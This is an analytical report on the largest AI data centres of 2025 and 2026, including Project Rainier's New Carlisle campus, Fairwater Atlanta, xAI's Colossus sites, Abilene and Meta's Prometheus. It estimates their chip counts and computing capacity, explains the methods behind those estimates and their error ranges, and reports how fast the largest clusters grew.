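Press reports of a million chips do not all refer to a single campus. SiliconANGLE wrote that New Carlisle would probably pass 1 million by the end of 2025. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in October that Claude was already running on 1 million Trainium2 chips, but that figure covered all of Project Rainier, which spans three states. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* describes a Mississippi campus that is probably part of the project and holds an estimated 214,000 H100-equivalents, or 326,000 Trainium2 chips. Adding New Carlisle's 457,000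 gives an estimated total of about 783,000 for the two sites in October, rising to just over 1 million in December.

A million chips is therefore plausible for Project Rainier in late 2025, but not for New Carlisle alone. Epoch AI estimates that the campus passed a million in March 2026, when five more buildings opened. Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS’s Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic* describes "nearly half a million" chips as spread over several sites, although AWS's chief executive placed about that many in Indiana alone.

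### Fairwater Atlanta

Microsoft is a tenant at its Atlanta site. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) found through public records that the site lies within a 615-acre campus developed by QTS, a data-centre company, and reported that the site began operating in October. Microsoft owns the chips and probably shares them with OpenAI.

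In its June 2026 series, Epoch AI estimated the site at 370,000 H100-equivalents from 14 October 2025. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* later raised this to 388,000, with 321 MW of IT power in two buildings. Microsoft has disclosed that the site uses GB200s, each equal to 2.53 H100s, so the newer estimate implies

388,000 ÷ 2.53 ≈ 153,000 GPUs.

The older one implies 146,000. Either way, Atlanta overtook New Carlisle with about a third as many chips and four-fifths of the electricity.

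Microsoft's public statements do not confirm the count. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* mentions "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs, but for a network that will link several sites. Colossus 2 allows a rough check because its owner has published a chip count. Its first 110,000 GB200s correspond to 239 MW of IT power, or 2.17 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 321 MW would supply 148,000 GPUs. This agrees with the count and supports the conversion from power to chips, although the 321 MW is itself an estimate based partly on the visible cooling equipment.

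Atlanta was probably the largest site in October, but the estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI expects its capacity estimate for a record holder to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time, and its date to be within three months. If Amazon had 500,000 chips running, Atlanta was ahead by only 18%.

### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

xAI expanded its first Memphis site again in the summer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* adds 30,000 GB200s to the 200,000 older GPUs on 22 July 2025, which gives

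200,000 + 30,000 × 2.53 ≈ 276,000 H100-equivalents.

The site then had 230,000 GPUs, more NVIDIA chips than any other known site in 2025. Anthropic gave a similar figure, over 220,000, when it rented the whole site the following year.

Epoch AI lowers its estimate of the site's capacity to 209,000 H100-equivalents for mid-September to early November. Satellite images showed that xAI had removed some of the air-cooled chillers while it was still adding cooling towers, and a third substation did not yet appear to be connected. The GPUs were presumably still in the building, but xAI may have been unable to run them all. The lower estimate corresponds to between 163,000 and 204,000 working GPUs, depending on whether xAI switched off old or new chips.

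xAI also opened a second site in the city. The best evidence for its size is the S-1, the document that SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, filed before selling shares to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the S-1 describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the GPU servers alone and estimates total IT power at 239 MW. The chips amount to 278,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than all of Colossus 1 with less than half as many GPUs.

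The opening date is less certain than the chip count. Epoch AI bases its date on a satellite image from 19 October 2025, in which the gas turbines and batteries looked ready, and cites posts by Musk as support. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*, an article on the site's later expansion, says the data centre started up in January 2026.

If Epoch AI's dates are right, the two Memphis sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, together had 340,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, equivalent to 554,000 H100s. That was more than New Carlisle had, so New Carlisle holds the December record only if the Memphis sites are counted separately, as Epoch AI does. Epoch AI defines a data centre as one or more nearby buildings with a shared hardware owner or facility operator, usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them.

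### Abilene, Goodyear and Google's campuses

The campus in Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Crusoe developed the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe declared the first two buildings operational on 30 September 2025 (Oladimeji, 2025, *Crusoe's Abilene Data Center Campus id Officially Live*).

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts only one working building at that date, because trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the other. It estimates that the first building held 50,000 GB200s and counts the second as working from 24 December. Together the two had about 101,000 GPUs, equivalent to 255,000 H100s. If Crusoe's announcement meant both buildings were full, Abilene reached this size three months earlier, but it still would not have been the largest site.

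Microsoft's Goodyear campus in Arizona grew from 58,000 to 205,000 H100-equivalents in September, when its third and fourth buildings opened. Epoch AI lists both H100s and Blackwell GPUs there. If the first two buildings hold H100s and the newer ones GB200s, the count is

58,000 + 147,000 ÷ 2.53 ≈ 116,000 GPUs.

Microsoft has indicated that it trained its own MAI-Thinking-1 model there.

Google's New Albany campus in Ohio was about as powerful as Goodyear. In its June 2026 series, Epoch AI puts New Albany at 210,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, twice its level that June. This would be about 226,000 chips if all were TPU v6e, and more if Google kept older generations there. Google's Papillion campus was closer to New Carlisle by chip count, with an estimated 447,000 TPUs compared with New Carlisle's 457,000 chips. That difference is well within the error of both estimates, so New Carlisle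 had a clear lead in chip count only after it expanded in December.

### The largest Chinese sites

Epoch AI's June 2026 series listed Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei, in Hebei province, at 66,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and 130,000 in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* has since cut these figures to 16,000 and 32,000. It now assumes the campus uses the H20, a chip with reduced computing power that NVIDIA designed for China under US export controls. Alibaba owns the chips and probably uses them itself.

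Globaia, which copies Epoch AI's data, lists 213,211 H20s at Zhangbei in January 2026. Under the revised estimate, each is worth about 0.15 H100s. Half of the campus in September 2025 would have held about 107,000 H20s. At full size, Zhangbei had nearly as many NVIDIA chips as Colossus 1 but about a ninth of the computing power.

A campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, developed by the Chinese data-centre company VNET, now ranks well above Zhangbei. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates its capacity at 21,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025, 94,000 in November and 123,000 in December, all from Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI speculates that ByteDance owns and uses the chips.

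Before a revision recorded in its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI equated 118,000 of these chips at Huawei's Horinger campus, another Chinese site, with 89,000 H100s, or about 0.75 H100s per chip. At that ratio, Ulanqab would have had about 163,000 chips in December. Both the number and the type of chip are inferences from the buildings, their cooling and which chips were on sale. Horinger itself was much smaller in 2025, at 19,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

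The table gives the latest estimates for the main sites. Dates are in 2025.

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents | Conversion | Estimated chips | Chip owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | February | 200,000 | 1 per H100 or H200 | 200,000 | xAI | xAI |
| New Carlisle | June | 300,000 | ÷ 0.656 | 457,000 Trainium2 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 1 | July | 276,000 | 200,000 + 76,000 ÷ 2.53 | 230,000 | xAI | xAI |
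| Goodyear | September | 205,000 | 58,000 + 147,000 ÷ 2.53 | 116,000 | Microsoft | Microsoft, probably OpenAI |
| Zhangbei | September | 16,000 | ÷ 0.15 | 107,000 H20s | Alibaba | Probably Alibaba |
| Fairwater Atlanta | October | 388,000 | ÷ 2.53 | 153,000 | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Colossus 2 | October | 278,000 | ÷ 2.53 | 110,000 | xAI | xAI |
| Ulanqab | December | 123,000 | ÷ 0.75 | 163,000 Ascend 910C | Possibly ByteDance | Possibly ByteDance |
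| New Carlisle | December | 471,000 | ÷ 0.656 | 718,000 Trainium2 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Abilene | December | 255,000 | ÷ 2.53 | 101,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |

### Why NVIDIA chip counts stopped growing

The largest number of NVIDIA GPUs at a single site rose by only 15% between February and December 2025. Over the same months, the highest computing power at any NVIDIA site nearly doubled, and the highest across all sites grew 2.4-fold.

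| Month in 2025 | Most NVIDIA GPUs installed on one site | Most powerful NVIDIA site (H100-equivalents) | Most powerful site of any kind (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 200,000, Colossus 1 | 200,000, Colossus 1 | 200,000, Colossus 1 |
| July | 230,000, Colossus 1 | 276,000, Colossus 1 | 300,000, New Carlisle |
| October | 230,000, Colossus 1 | 388,000, Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000, Fairwater Atlanta |
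| December | 230,000, Colossus 1 | 388,000, Fairwater Atlanta | 471,000, New Carlisle |

The main reason is that builders switched to Blackwell chips while electricity still limited the size of a site. At Colossus 1, the first 100,000 H100s needed 139 MW of IT power, or 1.39 kilowatts each. The 30,000 GB200s that xAI added in July needed 62 MW, or about 2.07 kilowatts each. A GB200 therefore uses about 1.5 times as much power as an H100, but it computes 2.5 times as fast. A site with a fixed power supply can hold fewer GB200s than H100s but gets about 1.7 times as much computing power from them.

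Fairwater Atlanta's 321 MW could have powered about 231,000 H100s, almost exactly the number of GPUs at Colossus 1. Microsoft instead installed about 153,000 GB200s, which are equivalent to 388,000 H100s. At Goodyear, each of the two pairs of buildings probably holds about 58,000 GPUs, but the newer pair draws 50% more power than the older one and has 2.5 times the computing power.

The total supply of chips did not limit cluster size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, put worldwide deliveries at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, of which the Atlanta site had less than 3%. Its 153,000 GPUs were about 5% of the 3 million Blackwell GPUs NVIDIA had shipped by October.

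Owners also spread their new GPUs over several sites. xAI put 110,000 GB200s into Colossus 2 and only 30,000 into Colossus 1, and Microsoft opened buildings in Arizona and Georgia within about six weeks of each other. Each company's total number of GPUs could therefore keep growing while the largest number at one site hardly changed.

Part of the plateau comes from counting each Blackwell GPU as one chip, although it contains two dies. Counted by dies, Colossus 1 grew from 200,000 to 260,000 in July, and Atlanta had about 307,000 in October, so the die count at the largest site rose by about half.

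Amazon instead increased its computing power with many slower chips and much more electricity. New Carlisle had about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 720 for the first phase of Colossus 1 and 1,200 for Atlanta. New Carlisle regained the record in December because it had nearly twice Atlanta's power supply.

The plateau would disappear if Atlanta had held far more GPUs than Epoch AI estimated, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 1.5 for the site to match Colossus 1. Epoch AI expects most of its errors to be smaller than that. A more serious possibility is that Epoch AI missed a larger site. It thinks its record series probably lacks at least one point, and most of the sites it covers are in the United States.

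### The record in 2026

New Carlisle extended its lead in March 2026, when Epoch AI estimates that it reached 686,000 H100-equivalents with about 1.05 million Trainium2 chips. In the June series, Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, took the lead twice, with 490,000 H100-equivalents in February and 760,000 in May.

Later evidence removed Prometheus from the list of record holders. Meta assembled the site from weatherproof tents, leased facilities and conventional buildings along the length of a business park, which makes it hard to tell which structures contain working AI chips. Epoch AI had assumed that five of Meta's existing buildings there were the ones the company had filled with 129,000 H100s. In April 2026 an industry expert told Epoch AI that they were not, and that the first tent was not for AI.

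The newer tents also began operating later than the June series implied. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now treats them as unfinished in May. On 31 August, an infrared drone video showed warm roof vents on four of the six tents in one group, and about 69% of the adjoining power plant's capacity was running, which is consistent with four tents operating. Epoch AI now estimates that the site had 87,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, 419,000 in January 2026 and 536,000 in August. New Carlisle was larger on each of those dates.

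Fairwater Atlanta and Colossus 2 both doubled in the middle of June. Epoch AI dates Atlanta's increase to 769,000 H100-equivalents one day before Colossus 2's increase to 1,112,000, but neither date is accurate to the day. The Colossus 2 figure again comes largely from SpaceX's S-1, which adds 110,000 GB300s and then at least 220,000 more to the original GB200s:

(110,000 + 110,000 + 220,000) × 2.53 ≈ 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

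The S-1 described the last 220,000 GPUs as the next phase of expansion. The cooling equipment and gas turbines visible in June were sufficient for this phase, so Epoch AI concluded that SpaceXAI had completed it. With 440,000 GPUs, Colossus 2 had almost twice as many as Colossus 1, and the plateau in NVIDIA GPU counts was over.

In early November 2026, Epoch AI still put Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, just ahead of Abilene. Colossus 2 ranked second by electric power, with 946 MW to New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Within about a month, Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW, which put the site first on both measures. *KI-Rechenleistung* (2026), an article on the German financial site aktiencheck.de, shows that Epoch AI now dates the higher power figure to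 October, so the site had probably passed 1.1 million H100-equivalents well before November.

The next table shows the capacity of the five largest sites through the year, in thousands of H100-equivalents at the end of each month. The December 2026 column gives Epoch AI's most recent estimates.

| Site | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | December 2026 | Estimated chips, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
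| Colossus 2 | 278 | 278 | 1,112 | 1,475 | 583,000 |
| Abilene | 255 | 255 | 509 | 1,019 | 403,000 |
| New Carlisle | 471 | 686 | 686 | 818 | about 1.15 million |
| Prometheus | 87 | 419 | 419 | 770 | 304,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 388 | 388 | 769 | 769 | 304,000 |

New Carlisle's total needs a different conversion for its two newest buildings. They have the same computing power per megawatt as later buildings that Epoch AI expects to contain Trainium3, so Epoch AI appears to assume that these two contain Trainium3 as well. The campus would then have about 1.05 million Trainium2 and 100,000 Trainium3 chips. It remains the largest of the five by chip count but third by computing power.

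Abilene doubled in size twice. Oracle said in April that only 200 MW was operational, so Epoch AI moved its estimated date for the third and fourth buildings to May. In September Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI assumes the last two followed on 1 November, based on how long an earlier building took.

SpaceXAI has become a large supplier of computing power to its competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, and Epoch AI assumes that it began using the site in June. SpaceXAI still owns the chips. The site served xAI in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI's record series lists Anthropic as the user for those years because it shows each site's current user for every date. ServerNews also reports that SpaceXAI has large rental deals with Google and the AI company Reflection.

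Whether Colossus 2 is the largest site depends on how a site is defined. ServerNews describes an infrastructure cluster that began in Memphis and expanded across the state border into Southaven, Mississippi. Its first three data centres are to hold 330,000, 220,000 and 220,000 GPUs, or 770,000 in total. Epoch AI's latest estimate is equivalent to about three-quarters of that total. Under Epoch AI's definition of a data centre, these buildings form one site. If a site has to be one contiguous campus, the ranking depends on how many of the buildings stand together, since the largest building alone would have only about 835,000 H100-equivalents when full. Abilene, with just over 1 million in eight buildings on one campus, may then be the largest.

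## How far can the public figures be trusted?

Estimates of the largest sites' computing capacity are usually right to within about 30%. Opening dates are less reliable, and there is very little public evidence of how many chips any company has used in a single training run.

### What "online" can mean

When a company announces that 100,000 chips are online, it may mean that the chips are installed, that they have power and cooling, that they are networked into one cluster, or that a single training run is using them all. Each of these counts is usually smaller than the one before. In September 2025, Colossus 1 contained 230,000 GPUs, but xAI could probably run only 163,000 to 204,000 of them, according to Epoch AI's lowered estimate for that autumn. In February 2025, when the site had 200,000 GPUs, Epoch AI noted a report of "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs". Public figures for chips in use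 at this scale are rare, and this one does not make clear whether a single job used all 150,000.

Few sources specify which of these they are counting. An exception is SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (June 2026), which reports Nameplate Compute Draw, the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each can draw. SpaceX warns that this does not measure actual consumption or use. The total for both Memphis sites was 1.0 gigawatt (GW) on 31 March 2026.

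The chips that SpaceX had reported as running do not add up to 1.0 GW. The filing gives 130 MW for the first 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts (kW) each, and 210 MW for 110,000 GB200s, or 1.91 kW each. At those rates, Colossus 1 draws

200,000 × 1.3 kW + 30,000 × 1.91 kW ≈ 317 MW.

The two clusters then running at Colossus 2 add 210 MW and 220 MW, bringing the total to about 750 MW, which is short of the nameplate figure. The missing 250 MW would power about 125,000 GB300s. SpaceX was then preparing to add at least 220,000 of these chips, so it had probably installed many that were not yet running. If the nameplate figure also includes network equipment, the gap is roughly 150 MW.

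### Kinds of evidence

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how much weight they deserve when estimating the number of chips at a site. The order would be different for other questions. For example, satellite images are better than any announcement for checking whether a building has a roof.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filings and technical papers | Chip type and number; in papers, the size of one training run | Exact dates; anything the company prefers not to publish |
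| Company announcements | Chip type and a rounded number | Whether the chips are running, and whether they are all on one site |
| Permits and utility records | Planned equipment and maximum power | What the company actually built, and which chips it installed |
| Satellite and drone images | Buildings, cooling equipment and approximate dates | Chip type, network and user |
| Analysts' estimates | A complete figure, where owners publish none | Errors inherited from any of the sources above |
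| Executives' posts | Early news of an expansion | Whether it has already happened |

Securities filings rank first because companies are legally liable for material misstatements in them and US regulators review them. *Post-mortem* (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026) reports that the regulator's staff raised 56 comments in their first letter to SpaceX, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 public offerings. The subjects it lists include user numbers, risk factors and tax, but not chip counts. The review is therefore a reason to expect careful wording, but not evidence that anyone outside the company counted the GPUs.

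Filings can also be vague about time. SpaceX reports that it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 28 February 2025 and the opening of the cluster to 19 October, 233 days later. Both figures can be right if SpaceX started counting at a later stage of the work, but SpaceX does not give a starting point in the filing.

Technical papers are the best source on individual training runs, but they cover only the runs that companies choose to describe. ByteDance's paper on one run, for example, gives the number of GPUs (12,288) and their utilisation, which photographs of a building could not show.

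Permits describe what a company may do or plans to do. According to Cleanview, the permit for Colossus 1 allowed 15 gas turbines, while aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak. Power supply can also exceed what the chips need. Cleanview puts the site's total supply at about 500 MW after xAI removed its temporary turbines, while Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 340 MW. Assuming that all 500 MW went to H100s would give an estimate of about 360,000 chips, over 50% more than the site has.

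Estimates based on backup generators can understate a site's size. Companies often install enough generators to carry the site's full load, so the number listed in an air-quality permit can indicate how large the site is. But Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak demand, and increasingly so at the largest sites.

Images show what a company has built, regardless of what it has announced. Epoch AI looks for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. But each image shows a site at only one moment. Epoch AI notes that if a site is below 1 GW in one image and above it in the next, it could already be at 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the second date.

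Analysts combine all of these sources, but some of their work is easier for outsiders to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that SemiAnalysis sells its model rather than publishing it. Epoch AI publishes its method but gives little detail on how to interpret the satellite images.

The two groups' estimates of Colossus 1's computing capacity in September 2025 differ by a factor of 1.3, even though it is one of the best-documented sites in the world. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, described it as fully operational with about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s, or 276,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's lowered estimate for the same month is 209,000 H100-equivalents.

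Executives' posts are last in the table but still have some value. Musk's chip counts have been more reliable than his dates. He announced 100,000 H100s for Colossus 1 in 2024, and the same number appears in SpaceX's filing two years later.

### From megawatts to chips

When an owner doesn't publish a chip count, analysts usually work from cooling equipment to power and from power to chips. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses becomes heat, so the cooling system has to be about as large as the computers' power demand. Epoch AI uses two formulas:

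**IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead**

**number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip**

Epoch AI's model estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At Google's Omaha campus, for example, one building has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and each fan is 5.5 metres across. The model gives a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, equivalent to about 212 MW by standard conversions.

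The specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the figure in Epoch AI's model, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit some of those values, so the comparison is partly a test of the model on its own data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

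Mistaking the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the cooling model estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. This gap matters because Amazon's New Carlisle campus held the record for much of 2025.

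The second formula is simple if the chip is known. At 1.4 kW per H100, including network and storage, a site with 150 MW of IT power could run

150,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 107,000 H100s.

SpaceX's figure of 1.3 kW supports this conversion, since it probably covers the servers alone.

The 150 MW has to be IT power. Reports often give the power of the whole facility, which Epoch AI assumes is 1.2 times the IT power for large cloud companies and 1.4 times for others. If 150 MW is the facility's total, the site can run only 77,000 to 89,000 H100s.

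The type of chip matters more. The table shows what 150 MW of IT power would support with different chips. The Trainium2 and TPU rows use ratios from Epoch AI's estimates for New Carlisle and Google's Papillion campus, so they reflect Epoch AI's assumptions rather than independent measurements.

| Chips on the site | IT power per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 kW | 107,000 | 107,000 |
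| GB200 | 2.17 kW | 69,000 | 175,000 |
| Trainium2 | 0.87 kW | 172,000 | 113,000 |
| Google's older TPUs, mixed as at Papillion | 0.53 kW | 283,000 | 64,000 |

Chip counts inferred from a site's power are weaker evidence than they look, especially for Google and Amazon, which use their own chips. An analyst who assumed H100s at a site full of GB200s would overestimate the number of chips by 55% and underestimate the site's computing power by 39%. Confusing H100s with Trainium2 chips would hardly change the computing power estimate, but the chip count would be off by 60%.

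Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from the owner and the date. It estimates which chips each company has been buying and assumes that they go into use about three months after sale. This works well when a company buys mainly one kind of chip, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. For Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei, assuming the slower H20 cut Epoch AI's estimate by three-quarters.

Having several sources helps, but their estimates can still differ. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for each building at OpenAI's Abilene site, based on evidence such as substations, cooling equipment, gas turbines and the developer's own reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, a gap of 37% between the lowest and the highest. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

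### Colossus 1: a disputed date and a disputed count

Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* dates the opening of Colossus 1 to July 2024, with 100,000 H100s. The power supply makes this doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that 100,000 H100s needed 139 MW, and the grid connection provided only 8 MW that month. xAI would have had to generate about 130 MW on site, which would take eight turbines of the 16.5 MW type that Cleanview later identified there. xAI did bring in generators that summer, so the grid connection alone does not rule out a July opening.

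The construction dates are stronger evidence. Since the build took 122 days, xAI would have had to start by 31 March to finish by 31 July. Epoch AI dates the first sign of construction, a new road, to 24 April. A build that started then would have finished on 24 August, close to Musk's announcement on 2 September.

If xAI began training in July, it probably used a small part of the cluster. Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 H100s were working on 11 August, enough to fill one of the four halls, which is consistent with this.

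It is less clear when the four halls began to work together. The report of jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs in February 2025 is evidence against rumours that xAI had not designed them to run as a single system, at least for the later, larger site. The public record supports 100,000 installed H100s in September 2024, with enough power to run them, but it does not establish that one training run used them all.

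xAI's count for the enlarged site is also inconsistent. The same xAI web page gives both 200,000 and 180,000 H100s, and describes each number as "in a single interconnected cluster". The lower number might date from an earlier stage of the expansion or leave out chips that were not on the main network, but xAI does not explain the difference.

The page also lists a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chips can read their own memory) of 170 petabytes per second, which fits neither count. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so 200,000 of them would reach 670 petabytes per second, and 170 corresponds to only about 51,000 chips. The page gives each server 2.8 terabits per second of network bandwidth, but the nine 400-gigabit cards in other descriptions of the hardware add up to 3.6. These look like careless or outdated entries on a promotional page.

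The dispute barely affects estimates of the site's size, because the two counts differ by only 10%. In 2026, xAI gave a total of over 220,000 GPUs, which is consistent with about 200,000 older chips and up to 30,000 newer ones.

### Colossus 2: a gigawatt in January 2026?

In January 2026, Musk announced on X that Colossus 2 was running and was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. He said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April, as Teslarati reported. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* covered the announcement on 18 January.

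Epoch AI disputed it the next day in a post reproduced in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI concluded that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter, when colder air helps cooling equipment release heat. 3DTested gives the cooling capacity as about 350 MW.

At the power per chip in SpaceX's filing, 550,000 GPUs would need

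550,000 × 1.91 kW ≈ 1.05 GW

for the servers alone. The gigawatt and the 550,000 chips therefore fit together, but as a description of the planned cluster. Cooling of 350 MW would have been enough for at most about 160,000 GPUs.

Epoch AI's estimate for 13 January is even lower, at 278,000 H100-equivalents and 239 MW of IT power. That is 110,000 GB200s, a fifth of the advertised number. A satellite image from that day showed one new array of large fans almost complete and two more under construction, so xAI was evidently still expanding the site quickly.

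Musk's claim exceeds the estimate even on more generous readings. If he meant the power of the whole facility, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.3 times the IT power, a gigawatt would still require about 770 MW of IT power, more than three times the estimate. Including Colossus 1 would bring the combined IT power of the two sites to 579 MW, or about 750 MW with cooling and other overheads.

Epoch AI may have dated the next cluster too late. SpaceX reports that it brought a second group of 110,000 chips online in 64 days. If those 64 days began when the first cluster opened on 19 October, the second would have been ready on 22 December, and the site would have had 430 MW of server power in January. That is still less than half a gigawatt, but 350 MW of cooling could not have supported it at full load.

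SpaceX's filing is the strongest evidence against the claim. It lists 1.0 GW as the installed total for the two Memphis sites combined at the end of March, more than two months after Musk claimed that much for one of them. SpaceX still describes itself in the filing as the first to deploy a gigawatt-scale training cluster. However, the glossary defines "gigawatt-scale" facilities as those designed to generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt, so a site can qualify while using far less power.

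Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 reached the advertised 550,000 GPUs in October 2026, about nine months later than Musk had claimed. In early December, its estimate of the site's power was still below the 1.5 GW he had promised for April.

Epoch AI's first forecast for Colossus 2 was also too early. In November 2025 it expected the site to pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, and in January it moved the date to May. Its later estimates imply about 640 MW in early April and over 1.2 GW in mid-June, so the second forecast was about right.

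The June estimate relies partly on the company's own S-1 filing, which implies at least 830 MW for the GPU servers. Epoch AI raised this to 946 MW to include other computing equipment. The visible cooling could support only about 850 MW of IT power, and the power plant about 900 MW. These figures agree to within about 11%, but Epoch AI would probably have published a lower number without the filing.

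### Error ranges and missing sites

Epoch AI gives an 80% probability that its figures for record holders are accurate to within a factor of 1.3 in capacity and three months in date. For Fairwater Atlanta in October 2025, the capacity range is 298,000 to 504,000 H100-equivalents, so the top is about 1.7 times the bottom. Epoch AI has done less research on sites that never held the record, and its ranges for them are a factor of 1.5 and six months.

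Epoch AI's later revisions provide a rough check on its earlier estimates. The June 2026 series contains nine record points up to May 2026, and eight of them are within a factor of 1.3 of Epoch AI's current estimates for the same dates. The exception is Meta's Prometheus in May 2026, whose estimate fell from 760,000 to 419,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of 1.8. Eight out of nine is in line with the stated 80%, but this is a lenient test because some estimates may have stayed the same only for lack of new evidence.

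These ranges apply to sites that researchers have found. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their 2025 dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity. They relied mainly on company announcements, published models and Top500, a list of supercomputers whose owners choose to submit them for inclusion. Google rarely publicises its TPU clusters, and the dataset includes few of them. As a result, their paper names Colossus as the known system with the most chips in March 2025, although Papillion probably had more.

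Epoch AI's data-centre database covered about 26% of world capacity at the end of March 2026, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million. The world total is based on chip sales through 2025 and assumes that chips take three months to go into service. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first, so low coverage does not mean that the record holders are probably wrong. Still, the 15 million H100-equivalents missing from the database in March would have filled more than 20 campuses the size of New Carlisle, so chip supply does not rule out a larger unknown site. The better argument against one is that it would need hundreds of megawatts, and projects that large usually leave traces in permits, local news and satellite images. This argument is weaker outside the United States, where Epoch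 AI has searched less, and for buildings without visible cooling equipment.

Epoch AI suspects that a record-holding cluster is missing from the data. Adding it could only raise the record. But analysts can also overstate the record by mistaking a half-finished site for a working one, as happened with Prometheus.

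## How fast did the largest clusters grow?

Between January 2023 and December 2025, the largest number of NVIDIA GPUs on one site grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year. The highest computing power on one site grew faster, by a factor of 2.8 to 3.9 a year depending on the starting point. The best-known published growth factors are 1.6 a year for chips and 2.5 or 3.3 a year for computing power. The two computing power rates differ mainly because one study covers the ten leading systems since 2019 and the other covers only the largest site since August 2024.

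All of these are compound rates:

**annual growth = (value at the end ÷ value at the start)<sup>1 ÷ years</sup>**

A rate of 2 means doubling every year. Small differences in the rate compound quickly. Over three years, growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies a quantity by about 16, and growth of 3.3 times a year by about 36.

### The ten leading systems since 2019

Pilz and colleagues began with 389 systems that opened between January 2019 and March 2025 and about which they had reasonably certain information. They kept the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful, at 16-bit precision, when they began operating. They estimated annual growth by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity over time. They also calculated rates for company-owned systems alone. The table shows the annual growth factors, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

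| Quantity | All owners, 16-bit | Companies only, 16-bit | Companies only, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.5 (2.4–2.7) | 2.7 (2.5–2.9) | 3.2 (2.8–3.6) |
| Number of chips | 1.6 (1.5–1.8) | 1.8 (1.7–2.0) | 2.1 (1.9–2.5) |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 (1.5–1.7) | 1.5 (1.4–1.6) | 1.5 (1.4–1.6) |
| Power | 2.0 (1.8–2.2) | 2.2 (2.0–2.4) | 2.6 (2.3–2.9) |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 (1.8–2.1) | 2.1 (1.9–2.3) | 2.4 (2.1–2.7) |

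In the first column, more chips and better chips contributed equally, since 1.6 × 1.6 is about 2.5. Power and cost rose faster than the number of chips because newer chips each used more electricity and cost more. Dividing the growth rates of power and cost by that of the number of chips gives an increase of about 20% a year in both power and cost per chip.

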